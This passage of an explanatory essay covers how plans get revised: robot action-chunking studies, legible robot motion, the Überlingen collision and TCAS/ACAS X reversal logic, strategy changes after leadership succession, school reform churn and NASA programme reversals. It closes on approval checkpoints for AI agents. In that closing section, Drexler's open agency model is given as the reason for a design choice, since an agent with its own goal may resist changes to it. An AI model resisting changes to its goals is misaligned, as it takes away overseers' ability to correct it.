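| Pause between chunks | 80.5% | 71.8% | 67.0% |
| Switch without joining | 82.5% | 82.5% | 46.0% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.5% | 86.8% | 71.7% |
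| Real-time chunking | 82.3% | 84.8% | 75.3% |
| REMAC | 90.3% | 94.3% | 81.2% |

Temporal ensembling did respectably here, perhaps because grasping a single object offers few distinct strategies to average.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ChunkFlow*, divide each chunk into three zones. The frozen zone contains actions the robot has already committed to, the editable zone overlaps with the old chunk, and the future zone is new. Across an editable zone of $O$ actions, the new chunk's share of the executed action rises evenly from 0 to 1:

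$$w_t=\frac{t-1}{O-1}.$$

Blending still averages the two chunks, so if the old one goes left and the new one goes right, the result passes through the middle. ChunkFlow therefore also penalizes disagreement between overlapping chunks during training. The policy also takes its last few actions as input, which can indicate whether it was already going left or right.

ChunkFlow succeeded on 93.4% of long tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 92.6% for a standard model. Adding real-time chunking to the standard model made its joins smoother but lowered its success rate to 83.7%. The case for training is weaker on another benchmark, CALVIN, where a combination of three smoothing methods that require no retraining matched ChunkFlow's average of 4.30 out of five tasks completed.

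Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that real-time chunking got much worse on the hard grasp when they added delay, although Black and colleagues had found no decline. The robots ran at different speeds, 15 and 50 actions a second, and used different models. Engineers should therefore test real-time chunking on their own robot before relying on its tolerance of delay.

### When an object moves during a chunk

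If a cup moves just after the robot takes an observation, the robot won't see the movement until its next observation, $s$ steps later, and can't act on it for another $d$ steps. With a delay of 6 steps, a commitment length of 25 and 20 ms per step, the response can take up to

$$(25+6)\times20=620\text{ ms}.$$

Replanning as often as the delay allows ($s=6$) reduces this to 240 ms, although the pull towards the old chunk can weaken the response for a little longer.

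Liu, Hamid and colleagues measured the trade-off on Push-T, the block-pushing task from the section on finding causes, by adding random disturbances to the robot's actions. The table shows success rates.

| How the robot runs its policy | No noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commits to each chunk, single draw | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Commits to each chunk, bidirectional decoding | 66.1% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
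| Replans every step, single draw | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Replans every step, bidirectional decoding | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

With a single draw, committing to a chunk scored 15 points higher than replanning every step when there was no noise, and 16 points lower under the strongest noise. Bidirectional decoding helped in every case, but without noise it recovered only about a third of what the robot lost by replanning every step.

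Bidirectional decoding was also tested on real robots with moving objects. One robot had to pick up a cup that someone was pulling along on a string, and another had to drop an object into a cup that a person was moving. With bidirectional decoding, the first robot picked up the moving cup at least twice as often as with the other methods.

Kinetix also tests reactions, because its tasks are fast and its actions are noisy. Real-time chunking did better there the more often it replanned. Black and colleagues point out that in most other simulated benchmarks little moves unless the robot moves it, so a robot can score well even if it rarely replans. A high score on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence that a robot can react.

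Success rates also depend on factors other than reaction time. An engineer could measure reaction time directly by moving the object at random moments within a chunk and recording how long the robot's commands take to change. A robot near people needs a stop that can interrupt a chunk, including its fixed actions.

### Where long chunks go wrong

*When to Switch* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) examined where errors occur within long chunks. Actions further ahead were less accurate, but errors were largest where one subskill ended and the next began, for instance when the robot stopped approaching an object and started to grasp it. These transition errors grew with chunk length because the policy had to predict the timing of the transition further in advance.

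Their method, RACE, identifies transitions in the demonstrations from abrupt changes in the actions. It then trains the policy to predict when transitions will come and to use those predictions when generating a chunk. The table shows success rates on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks. The baseline is the original model in the top row and a version fine-tuned for the longer chunk in the other rows.

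| Actions executed per chunk | Comparison model | RACE |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 24.6% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| 15 | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 20 | 28.1% | 33.0% |

Both did best with ten actions, but RACE's performance fell less as chunks got longer. Timing also mattered. Shifting the predicted transitions by a single step reduced success with 20 actions from 33.0% to between 30% and 31%, which was lower than with the predictions removed altogether.

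On a real pick-and-place task, a fine-tuned model succeeded in 18 of 50 trials with 5-action chunks and 24 of 50 with 20-action chunks. RACE succeeded in 33 of 50 with 20-action chunks. All three setups used real-time chunking. The difference between 24 and 33 could be due to chance.

A robot could instead replan near transitions. PACE, which Yu and colleagues compare with their own method, does this by ending execution early, so the robot gets a new observation where its predictions are least reliable.

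### Why longer chunks sometimes help

Zhao and colleagues said that chunks reduce the number of decisions. Liu, Hamid and colleagues stressed that a longer chunk makes the robot more consistent by keeping it on one strategy. Other researchers suggested that the network learns more about the task by predicting many actions.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested these explanations using delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy therefore makes as many decisions as a policy without chunks, without committing to a sequence of actions.

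| Success rate | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Equal-weight average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 86.0% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 42.2% |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunks or better, so neither fewer decisions nor commitment to a sequence can explain most of the benefit there. Lazzati and colleagues found that old observations help partly because they make human pauses easier to predict, since an image from before the pause shows when it began. Old observations also come from a time when the robot had drifted less from the demonstrations.

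The researchers proved that, for smooth, predictable systems, the worst-case loss over $T$ steps can grow as $2^T$ if a policy uses the latest observation, but no faster than $(k+1)^{T/k}$ if it uses either chunks or delays of $k$ steps. For $T=20$ and $k=5$, $2^T$ is about a million and $(k+1)^{T/k}$ is 1,296.

On Tool Hang, policies with a fixed delay did much worse than policies that executed chunks. Lazzati and colleagues explain this by comparing a chunked policy to a group of predictors, each using an observation of a different age. Executing a chunk uses each predictor in turn, so no single predictor's errors dominate. To test this, they had the robot choose a delay at random at every step, which made up most of the difference.

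Random delays mix actions from different chunks, so they should fail at the obstacle, where one chunk goes left and another right. They worked here probably because the trained policies seldom had such distinct options, as Lazzati and colleagues confirm. Their tasks also involved few sudden changes, so acting on old observations did little harm. The findings are therefore compatible with Legato's, whose bowl-stacking task offered several bowls and two arms. (In *LePlanner*, longer commitment helped for yet another reason, because each replan reset the deadline.)

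An engineer can use the frozen-snapshot test to find out which case applies, drawing perhaps 100 chunks from one observation taken just before the possible routes diverge. If the chunks form a single cluster, averaging them is probably safe. If they form two clusters, the robot should keep to one until an observation gives it a reason to switch.

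## Changing a plan that people are relying on

When a robot switches from one bowl to another, it loses a second or two. But a person who has already set out a lid for the first bowl has to notice the change, understand it, undo what they have begun and start again. They may also rely less on the robot's next plan.

How much people lose when a plan changes depends on when they find out. Suppose a display shows that a robot will bring part A to a workbench in two minutes. The worker starts on a jig, the frame that will hold the part, which takes two minutes to set up and one to take apart. After 30 seconds, the planner switches to part B, which needs a different jig. If the display shows the change at once, the worker spends 15 seconds undoing the work so far, and B's jig is ready 45 seconds after the robot arrives. If the worker finds out only when the robot arrives, taking apart A's jig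 and setting up B's takes three minutes, one minute more than if the worker had prepared nothing.

Even with such late surprises, preparing saves time on average unless the plan changes on more than two jobs in three. That limit falls to one in four if taking the jig apart takes six minutes. But someone who has wasted their work a few times may stop preparing even when changes are much rarer than that, and then every job where the plan holds will take two minutes longer. The plan distances from the section on model predictive control don't capture these effects, because they measure which actions changed and not when people learn of the changes.

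### Motion that shows the goal

People also infer a robot's plan from how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they know the goal, and legible if it lets observers who don't know the goal infer it quickly. The two can conflict, because the most direct path to one cup may start much like the path to another.

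In their model, an observer who has watched the robot move from $S$ to $Q$ gives each possible goal $G$ a probability proportional to

$$P(G)\,\exp\bigl(V_G(S)-C-V_G(Q)\bigr),$$

where $P(G)$ is the probability before the robot moves, $C$ is the cost of the path so far, and $V_G$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from a given point. The observer therefore favours the goal for which the robot has made the smallest detour.

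Suppose a robot is equally likely to reach for either of two cups, which stand 40 cm apart and 1 metre in front of it, and cost is path length in units of 10 cm. If its hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup, an observer is 58% sure of the goal once the hand is 30 cm forward. If the hand instead swings 20 cm to the right over the same 30 cm, the observer is 74% sure, and the whole path is only 4% longer. However, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating the motion beyond a certain point confused people and made them less confident about the goal.

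*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea with 18 people who filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant worked out which one and gathered the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which reached the cup without hitting anything but could take an odd route. When the cups stood close together, participants identified the right one in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and functional motion was slowest. Legible motion did not significantly shorten the whole order, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess. Still, 12 of the 18 preferred legible motion.

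The functional motion looked most like a change of plan, because the arm could seem to head for one cup until the last moment and then take another. One participant thought the robot was searching before it chose, and another felt tricked. The researchers had picked the least legible of several functional paths, so a typical functional path would probably do less harm.

The robot never changed its goal in these trials. If it had, legible motion might have made things worse. When the robot had reached 30 cm forward, someone who starts work once they are 70% sure of the goal would still be waiting if the reach was straight, but would already have gone to the wrong ingredients if it was exaggerated. A robot that may well change its goal should therefore avoid signalling it too strongly.

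### Robots that adapt to their partners

People often welcome changes that respond to their own actions. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) found that human-robot teams worked more fluently, and people were more satisfied, when the robot adapted its motion to the person beside it.

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot that switches between avoiding a person and cooperating with them, depending on what the person seems to intend. Participants trusted it more than a robot that only shared the space, and found it less physically tiring than one that only cooperated. Judging from the reported statistics, each difference was about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. One advantage of the robot that only cooperated was that people felt safe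 because they had full control of it. The adaptive robot's switches probably caused little disruption because they followed something the person had just done.

Adaptation can also disrupt teamwork. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested software agents that helped people with simulated cockpit tasks. Overloaded participants rated the fluency of the teamwork at 3.07 with an agent trained by reinforcement learning and 2.67 with a fine-tuned version. The paper suggests that real-time adaptation may have disrupted the flow of the task, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

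These experiments give only indirect evidence about broken announcements. Much of the wider research on trust is also artificial, relying on scripted behaviour, simulations and robots controlled by a hidden person, as *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes. Researchers could test the effect of broken announcements directly by having an autonomous robot announce a goal and then switch to another at different moments. They could measure how much work people lose and how soon they act on the next announcement.

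### The Überlingen collision

Aviation has better records of what happens when instructions conflict or change. Large airliners carry TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that issues an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, when another aircraft comes too close. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A reversal swaps the instructions, so each crew must switch to the opposite manoeuvre and rely on the other crew to do the same.

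On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU. The table gives the main events from *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
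|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's pilot in command had called for a descent two seconds before the TCAS advisory to climb. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, whereas the Boeing operator's manual required crews to follow the advisory.

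The controller repeated the order to descend without knowing that TCAS had just instructed the Boeing to descend too, and was busy at another screen when the Boeing's crew reported this. The investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had acted against their TCAS advisory. They also blamed incomplete and contradictory rules. They recommended giving TCAS advisories priority over controllers' orders and sending the advisories to controllers automatically.

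### Why the advisories did not reverse

Version 7 of TCAS II, the standard at the time, could reverse an advisory but sometimes failed to. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar explain why in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (2006). It was designed on the assumption that its own crew would comply, so it kept an advisory that would have worked if they had. It also blocked reversals when the two aircraft were at almost the same height, as they may remain when both are descending.

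A reversal separates two aircraft much less if it comes late. Suppose both are at the same height and descending at 1,500 feet a minute when one crew receives a reversal. The crew takes five seconds to react, then pulls up with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute. If the reversal comes 20 seconds before the aircraft meet, they pass about 600 feet apart. If it comes ten seconds before, they pass about 100 feet apart, which is the vertical limit investigators use to define a near mid-air collision.

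Change CP112E removed both obstacles. The system now compares the aircraft's actual vertical speed with the advisory, and if the crew is not complying, it bases its plan on what they are doing. In a case like Überlingen, it could let the Tupolev continue down and instruct the Boeing to climb. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that a reversal would have prevented the collision. Zeitlin and colleagues say only that it might have. Their claim is easier to defend, because the result would have depended on when the reversal came and how fast the Boeing's crew responded.

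CP112E reduced near mid-air collisions by 46% in simulations of encounters prone to this fault, with one crew complying and the other not. At the lowest altitudes the reduction was only 24%, because advisories there come 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach and leave little time to detect that a crew isn't complying. When crews responded slowly, the reduction was about 10%.

The change can also cause a collision that the old logic would have prevented. If every crew complied, it would increase the risk by roughly one near mid-air collision in ten billion flight hours. It lowers the risk when compliance is below about 99%. Monitoring around Boston found that most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, so Zeitlin and colleagues had good reason to recommend the change.

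The new reversal logic, included in version 7.1, took years to put into service. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2012) reports that an EU rule published in December 2011 gave operators in European airspace until December 2015 to upgrade existing installations.

The wording of a reversal matters too. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that most reversals add an urgent "NOW", as in "Climb, climb NOW". But if a crew is slow to follow an advisory and the aircraft is still climbing or descending fast in the opposite direction, TCAS II may reverse the advisory to "Maintain vertical speed". This can confuse a pilot who has just begun to obey the first advisory, because the vertical speed has already changed. ACAS Xa, the newer system for airliners, instead names the direction and adds "NOW".

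### How ACAS X puts a cost on reversals

TCAS II chooses advisories with hand-written rules, while the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xa, uses a table that a computer calculates in advance. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory leads to possible next states with specified probabilities. They assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, a small penalty to issuing an advisory, and further penalties to strengthening or reversing one. The computer then works backwards from the possible collision, as in Bellman's method, to find, for each state, the advisory with the lowest expected total penalty.

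The penalty for a reversal therefore also affects the first advisory. Suppose another aircraft is at almost the same height and is equally likely to end up above or below. An immediate advisory has a 50% chance of needing a reversal, so waiting is better if it adds less than half the reversal penalty to the expected total penalty. In a simplified example by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the best policy waits briefly in such cases.

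The designers had to adjust the penalties by trial and error. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that the first version they tuned reversed advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite.

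After nine versions, ACAS X issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS in simulations based on real encounters. In separate safety simulations, the risk of a near mid-air collision was 59% lower. Reducing reversals evidently did not require accepting more risk, although the penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement in safety, because the whole method of choosing advisories had changed.

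Holland and colleagues accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred dangerously after the first advisory. Otherwise, they reasoned, the system should have chosen a better one first. ACAS X also tends to start with the mildest safe advisory and strengthen it if necessary. Pilots can then build on what they have already done, whereas a reversal would make them undo it. ACAS X strengthened advisories 6% more often than TCAS, but weakened a climb or descent to a level-off only 14 times, compared with more than 9,200 for TCAS.

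An infinite penalty for a second reversal has the same drawback as a frozen schedule. If the other aircraft manoeuvres again, the system can't reverse a second time, even if doing so would prevent a collision.

### Rules for changing a shared plan

Telling people about a change early leaves them less to undo, but if the change is still uncertain, the announcement may turn out to be wrong. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS II therefore issues a traffic advisory first, usually 10 to 13 seconds before any instruction to climb or descend. Pilots prepare to manoeuvre but must not do so on the advisory alone, and most advisories lead to no instruction. The display at the workbench could similarly mark part A as uncertain, so the worker can do work that is useful for either part. When someone is in danger, the robot should stop without waiting for certainty.

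Giving a reason for a change helps people check the new plan against what they know, and may help preserve their trust. In an emergency, there is no time to discuss it. For example, pilots should respond to a first collision-avoidance advisory within five seconds and inform the controller once they have time. Teams that may face urgent changes should agree beforehand whose instructions take priority, use a short, distinctive signal, and explain the change afterwards.

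Planners should also try to preserve work a person has begun. If the worker has spent 90 seconds on A's jig when B becomes preferable, switching would mean the robot arrives 135 seconds before B's jig is ready. Bringing B first is worthwhile only if it saves more than that delay. CP112E applies a similar idea when it lets a non-complying crew continue and redirects the other aircraft. This works only if continuing is safe and the other party can change in time. If the work is the danger, the person has to stop.

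Small revisions can wait and go out together, so that people don't keep stopping to read them. The formula for $T^*$ from the section on reconsidering plans gives a rough interval between batches. If each interruption takes 30 seconds, a revision arises every five minutes, and each one wastes 2% of the person's time until they hear of it, the best interval is about 16 minutes. A change that makes all their current work useless should go out immediately, because a 30-second delay wastes as much time as the interruption.

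## Keeping or reversing strategy after a change of leader

When a new leader changes an organization's strategy, whole departments may have to abandon years of work. The change may still be right, because a successor can stop a failing project that the old leader could not admit was a mistake. But successors can also drop a sound project just to build their own reputation.

### Why sitting leaders persist

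Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for it. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976. Participants imagined managing a company with two product lines. Some chose which line would get extra money, while others inherited that choice from someone else. All of them then saw how both lines had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the lines. When the chosen line had done badly, participants who had chosen it themselves gave it far more than those who had inherited the choice.

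Later experiments have given mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Their participants put more money into the more promising line. Unlike Staw, they did not ask people to justify their first choice, which may have made that choice easier to abandon. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result.

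People responsible for a decision may persist with it mainly because they prefer what they chose. In two experiments reported in *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009), people who had not made the original choice but agreed with it persisted about as much as those who had made it. A successor who shares the old leader's views may therefore be no better than the old leader at stopping a failing project.

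A leader may also persist to protect their reputation. In a series of experiments by Umphres (2020), 2,754 US adults rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident when those decision makers increased their commitment after an earlier investment. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A leader who privately expects a project to fail can therefore still gain in reputation by continuing it.

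### Separating the leader from the trouble

If successors correct such errors, strategy should change when leaders do. But failing organizations replace their leaders more often and also change strategy more often, whoever leads them.

Suppose 30 of 100 failing firms replace their chief executive, and half of the failing firms change strategy whether or not they have a new leader. Among 100 healthy firms, 10 replace their chief executive and a tenth change strategy, again regardless of who leads them. Then 16 of the 40 firms with new leaders change strategy (40%), compared with 44 of the other 160 (28%). New leaders seem to bring change even though they have no effect on strategy in this example. They may also get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway, since firms often replace a leader when results are unusually bad.

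To isolate the effect of a new leader, researchers look for departures unrelated to performance, such as deaths and retirements. *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (Weisbach, 1995) found that when their management changed, firms were more likely to sell a recent acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. The increase was about the same for apparent retirements at 65 as for resignations. However, the study included only ten acquisitions sold after a change of leader.

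Pan, Wang and Weisbach (*CEO Investment Cycles*, 2013) studied a much larger sample, 5,420 chief executives who took office between 1980 and 2009. They measured withdrawals from existing business in three ways: asset sales and discontinued operations in company records, announcements in the news, and business units that disappeared from company reports. 21.2% of firms sold assets or discontinued operations in the year after a new chief executive arrived, compared with 13.7% by the eighth year. After the 497 departures through death, illness or retirement, the share fell from 27% to 13%.

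The data on business units give the best evidence of correction. Neither a change of leader nor poor performance alone made a firm significantly more likely to close or sell a unit. But if a unit was among the least profitable 10% and the chief executive who started it had left, the annual chance of a closure or sale rose by about 7 percentage points. Leaders who wanted change for its own sake would have dropped healthy units too. Pan and colleagues compared units within the same firm and year, so firm-wide trouble can't explain the pattern.

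A board can present a dismissal as a retirement. Tantri (2024), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, avoids this problem by studying Indian government-controlled banks, whose chief executives must retire at 60. During the global financial crisis, 11 of 27 banks changed leaders under this rule. Regulators were letting banks restructure troubled loans without recording losses, so leaders could hide bad lending until after they had left.

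Banks with new leaders were 29% less likely to lend to firms that had been financially weak before the crisis, and 30% less likely to restructure those firms' loans. Tantri checked whether the old leaders persisted because they knew more about these borrowers. Later audits found more unrecorded losses at the old leaders' banks, and firms that borrowed from those banks invested less than borrowers from banks with new leaders. So the old leaders' persistence was probably a mistake, at least for the economy.

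The benefit depended on incentives. In normal times, new leaders treated weak borrowers the way old leaders did. Even during the crisis, new leaders put off recognizing losses if their banks were short of capital, because admitting the losses could have threatened the banks' survival.

New leaders can also overcorrect. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, used CEO retirements to show that incoming bank leaders set aside more money for bad loans and reduced lending. Share prices then fell. A successor has a reason to record losses early, while people still blame the predecessor. The fall suggests that investors saw the cuts as harmful, or that the cuts revealed bad news.

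Deaths and retirements make the timing of a succession close to random, but not the choice of successor, because a board that wants a new strategy can appoint someone who will bring one. The Indian banks also largely avoid this problem, because a committee chooses their leaders from a pool of candidates mainly by seniority.

### Insiders, outsiders and performance

Studies of strategic change often measure how far a firm shifts its spending between areas such as advertising, research and equipment. This shows the size of a change but not whether it was justified, and the same is true of measuring how much of a robot's plan was rewritten.

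*CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017) combined 60 samples covering 13,578 successions. On average, a succession reduced performance in the short term and had no significant direct effect in the long term. CEOs promoted from within changed strategy less than outsiders did and improved long-term performance. The additional change under outsiders was associated with lower long-term performance. Whether the previous leader had been forced out made no difference to performance.

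Quigley and colleagues (2019) found that outsiders produce more extreme results than insiders, both good and bad. Hiring an outsider may therefore be sensible for a firm that will probably fail on its present course, even if outsiders do worse on average.

Insider chief executives also differ in how much they change strategy. Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Why do some insider CEOs make more strategic changes than others?*, found that new insider chief executives made fewer changes if they had served longer on their own firm's board, and more if they had experience on other firms' boards. A company can therefore look for a fresh view without hiring an outsider.

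Outsiders made up 33% of new chief executives in the S&P 500 through September 2025, up from 18% in 2024, according to Conference Board figures reported by Fortune (2025). A Yale study from November 2025, described by Semafor, found that outsiders underperformed, most sharply in their first year. Unlike an insider, an outsider has to learn whom to trust while running the company.

Neither the meta-analysis nor the Yale study proves that outsiders cause worse results, because struggling firms may be more likely to hire outsiders. The evidence that successors close failing units is stronger than the evidence on which kind of successor performs better.

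Some reversals may also shorten the new leader's tenure. Georgakakis, Souitaris and colleagues (2025), in *Changing Ideological Regimes*, argue that a new chief executive is more likely to leave early when a liberal replaces a conservative, or the reverse, because the successor must undo the predecessor's influence during the demanding first years. An early departure would bring in another leader who might change course.

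### Successive reforms in US city schools

Leaders of city school districts sometimes leave before anyone can judge their plans. In *Spinning Wheels* (1998), Frederick Hess argues that many problems of urban education come from constant, fragmented reform. Hess surveyed 57 districts between 1992 and 1995, according to City Limits, a New York magazine.

Superintendents, who run the districts, usually stayed three years or less. They had to show quickly that they were making a difference, but better teaching takes longer to produce measurable results. Launching a reform was a visible achievement, and the next superintendent had the same reason to launch another. Hess calls the result "policy churn" and argues that it distracts teachers and principals from improving their work in the classroom.

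When a new leader drops the old strategy, the main loss is time, which a school district's accounts don't list separately. Suppose a reform takes five years to show results and each superintendent stays for three. If every new superintendent starts again, no reform gets a fair test, however good it is. Teachers who expect this may put little effort into the next reform, which makes it more likely to fail.

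Frank Macchiarola, a New York schools chancellor, became a popular hero for proposing to stop promoting pupils who had fallen behind. City Limits reports that he had been unable to fund and carry out the proposal by the time he retired in 1982, and that later research found that holding pupils back makes them more likely to drop out. So failing to sustain a reform can occasionally prevent harm.

Turnover remained high after Hess's study. In 2015, Dallas changed superintendents for the fourth time in 11 years, a rate that Education Next's *Beware of Superintendents Who Push for Too Much Reform* calls typical for urban districts. Bellwether (2016), an education nonprofit, put the average tenure of an urban superintendent at 3.2 years.

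Hess relied on interviews and comparisons between districts, so he can't rule out that struggling districts both lose superintendents and try more reforms. But his account helps explain why turnover seems to work better in companies, where a new chief executive can see which units lose money. A new superintendent can't easily tell a failed reform from one that needs more time.

### Reversals in NASA's human exploration programme

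NASA's projects often last longer than the administrations that start them. In 2010 President Obama proposed cancelling Constellation, the Moon programme that had begun under President Bush. Congress responded that year by ordering a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). In 2017 the Trump administration made the Moon the goal again, an effort that became the Artemis programme.

In early 2026, under a new administrator, Jared Isaacman, NASA changed its plans again. It stopped work on a more powerful upper stage for the SLS and switched from building a space station in lunar orbit to building a base on the Moon's surface.

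In *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined four systems that these decisions cancelled or repurposed. The office reported that the value of their contracts had grown from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion and that delivery dates had slipped by up to seven years. The $5.9 billion is not all waste, because it includes work that contractors had not yet done and equipment that NASA may still use.

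The worst overrun was on Mobile Launcher 2, a structure for assembling and launching the larger rocket. The contract was worth $383 million in June 2019, with delivery due in March 2023, and almost $1.6 billion when NASA stopped the work in February 2026, according to audit figures quoted in NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*. NASA later removed $1.6 billion of work on the launcher from its assets, according to Jspace News' *NASA's fiscal 2026 net cost rose 4% to $24.7 billion* (2026).

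Contractors objected that NASA was abandoning nearly complete hardware. Ars Technica's *13 years and $500 million for a stage adapter?* (2026) presents the audit as a justification for the cancellations. But past overruns can't settle whether NASA should have cancelled, because it can't recover that money either way. The auditors projected that the upper stage would have cost $3.7 billion in total. If NASA had already spent $3 billion of that, it would need to compare only the remaining $0.7 billion with what the stage was still worth and with the cost of any replacement.

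Other evidence supports a change of plan. The auditors expected the four systems' costs to rise by more than another $1 billion. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that two days before NASA announced its redesign on 27 February, an independent safety panel warned that the next landing mission involved too many untested steps. These problems did not depend on who led the agency, so Isaacman's arrival may have affected only when NASA acted on them.

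Earlier changes had contributed to the overruns, an example of how churn can create the delays and costs that justify the next reversal. A previous audit of the upper stage, also described in The Journal of Space Commerce, found that delivery had slipped from February 2021 to April 2027. It attributed the delay to changing technical requirements, competing funding priorities and orders from Congress to speed up the rocket's development.

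### What institutional remedies protect

Multi-year budgets protect work that takes longer than one leader's term. Like a frozen production schedule, they let people hire staff and order materials, but they can also keep funding a project that has lost its purpose. In 2025 Congress set aside $1.025 billion a year for the SLS through fiscal 2029 to stop the administration from ending it early, according to New Space Economy. The funding protected the rocket but not the upper stage that NASA dropped the following February. A safer budget would guarantee money until the first date at which results can show whether a project works. A school reform that takes five years would get five years of funding, with smaller reviews along the way to catch serious harm.

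Staggered terms, in which only some members of a board leave at a time, preserve knowledge and stop one election or appointment from overturning everything. They can also make promises more credible, which matters when a policy works only if people expect it to last, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. But they also keep people who approved a mistake on the board, where they can defend it. Pan and colleagues found that new chief executives closed fewer of their predecessors' failing units at firms with staggered boards. When the old chief executive stayed on as chairman, the chance of closing such a unit fell by 23%.

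Leaving a new chief executive unchecked also has drawbacks. Pan and colleagues also found that firms' acquisitions got worse as chief executives filled the board with their own appointees. Staggered terms should slow the replacement of board members. A board could keep staggered terms and still ask members who did not approve a project to lead its review.

Review thresholds force a decision that leaders might otherwise avoid. If NASA had required a new decision once a contract reached 150% of its original value, it would have had to reconsider Mobile Launcher 2 at about $575 million. A threshold can also protect a project by allowing a reversal only if the alternative is better by a set margin. But a threshold can measure the wrong thing. New Space Economy reports that Congress barred NASA from moving the SLS money unless a commercial alternative matched or exceeded the rocket's capabilities.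 A cheaper rocket that could do everything the missions need might still fail that test. Managers can also get around cost thresholds by delaying reports of an increase or moving spending to another contract.

Requiring a new leader to give reasons for reversing a plan discourages changes made for show and lets later leaders check those reasons. But if only reversals need reasons, keeping a bad plan becomes easier than dropping it, and Umphres's results suggest that observers already favour persistence. Leaders should therefore also have to justify continuing a major project.

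Written reasons may not improve the decision itself. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed 2021 attempt to replicate the finding that making people accountable reduces escalation. Written reasons are more likely to help if they include figures others can check: the cost to finish, the expected benefit from now on, the cost of the alternative, and the losses to people who have relied on the plan. If it is too early to estimate the benefit, the leader should give the date when evidence will be available and normally keep the project going until then.

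## Setting approval checkpoints for AI agents

At an approval checkpoint, an AI agent proposes a plan, and a person or another model approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. After approval, the agent carries out a limited part of the plan and returns for approval of the next part. An agent's plan can come up for approval several times an hour, much more often than a company might reopen its strategy because a new leader has arrived.

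The researcher Eric Drexler's open agency model is a general version of this arrangement. Some models generate varied plans, others help people compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen steps within limits on time and budget. Drexler thinks it is safer to use planners that take a goal as a prompt and produce plans on request, because an agent with its own goal may resist changes to it. But nothing in such a planner makes it continue its last plan, so the rest of the system has to provide continuity.

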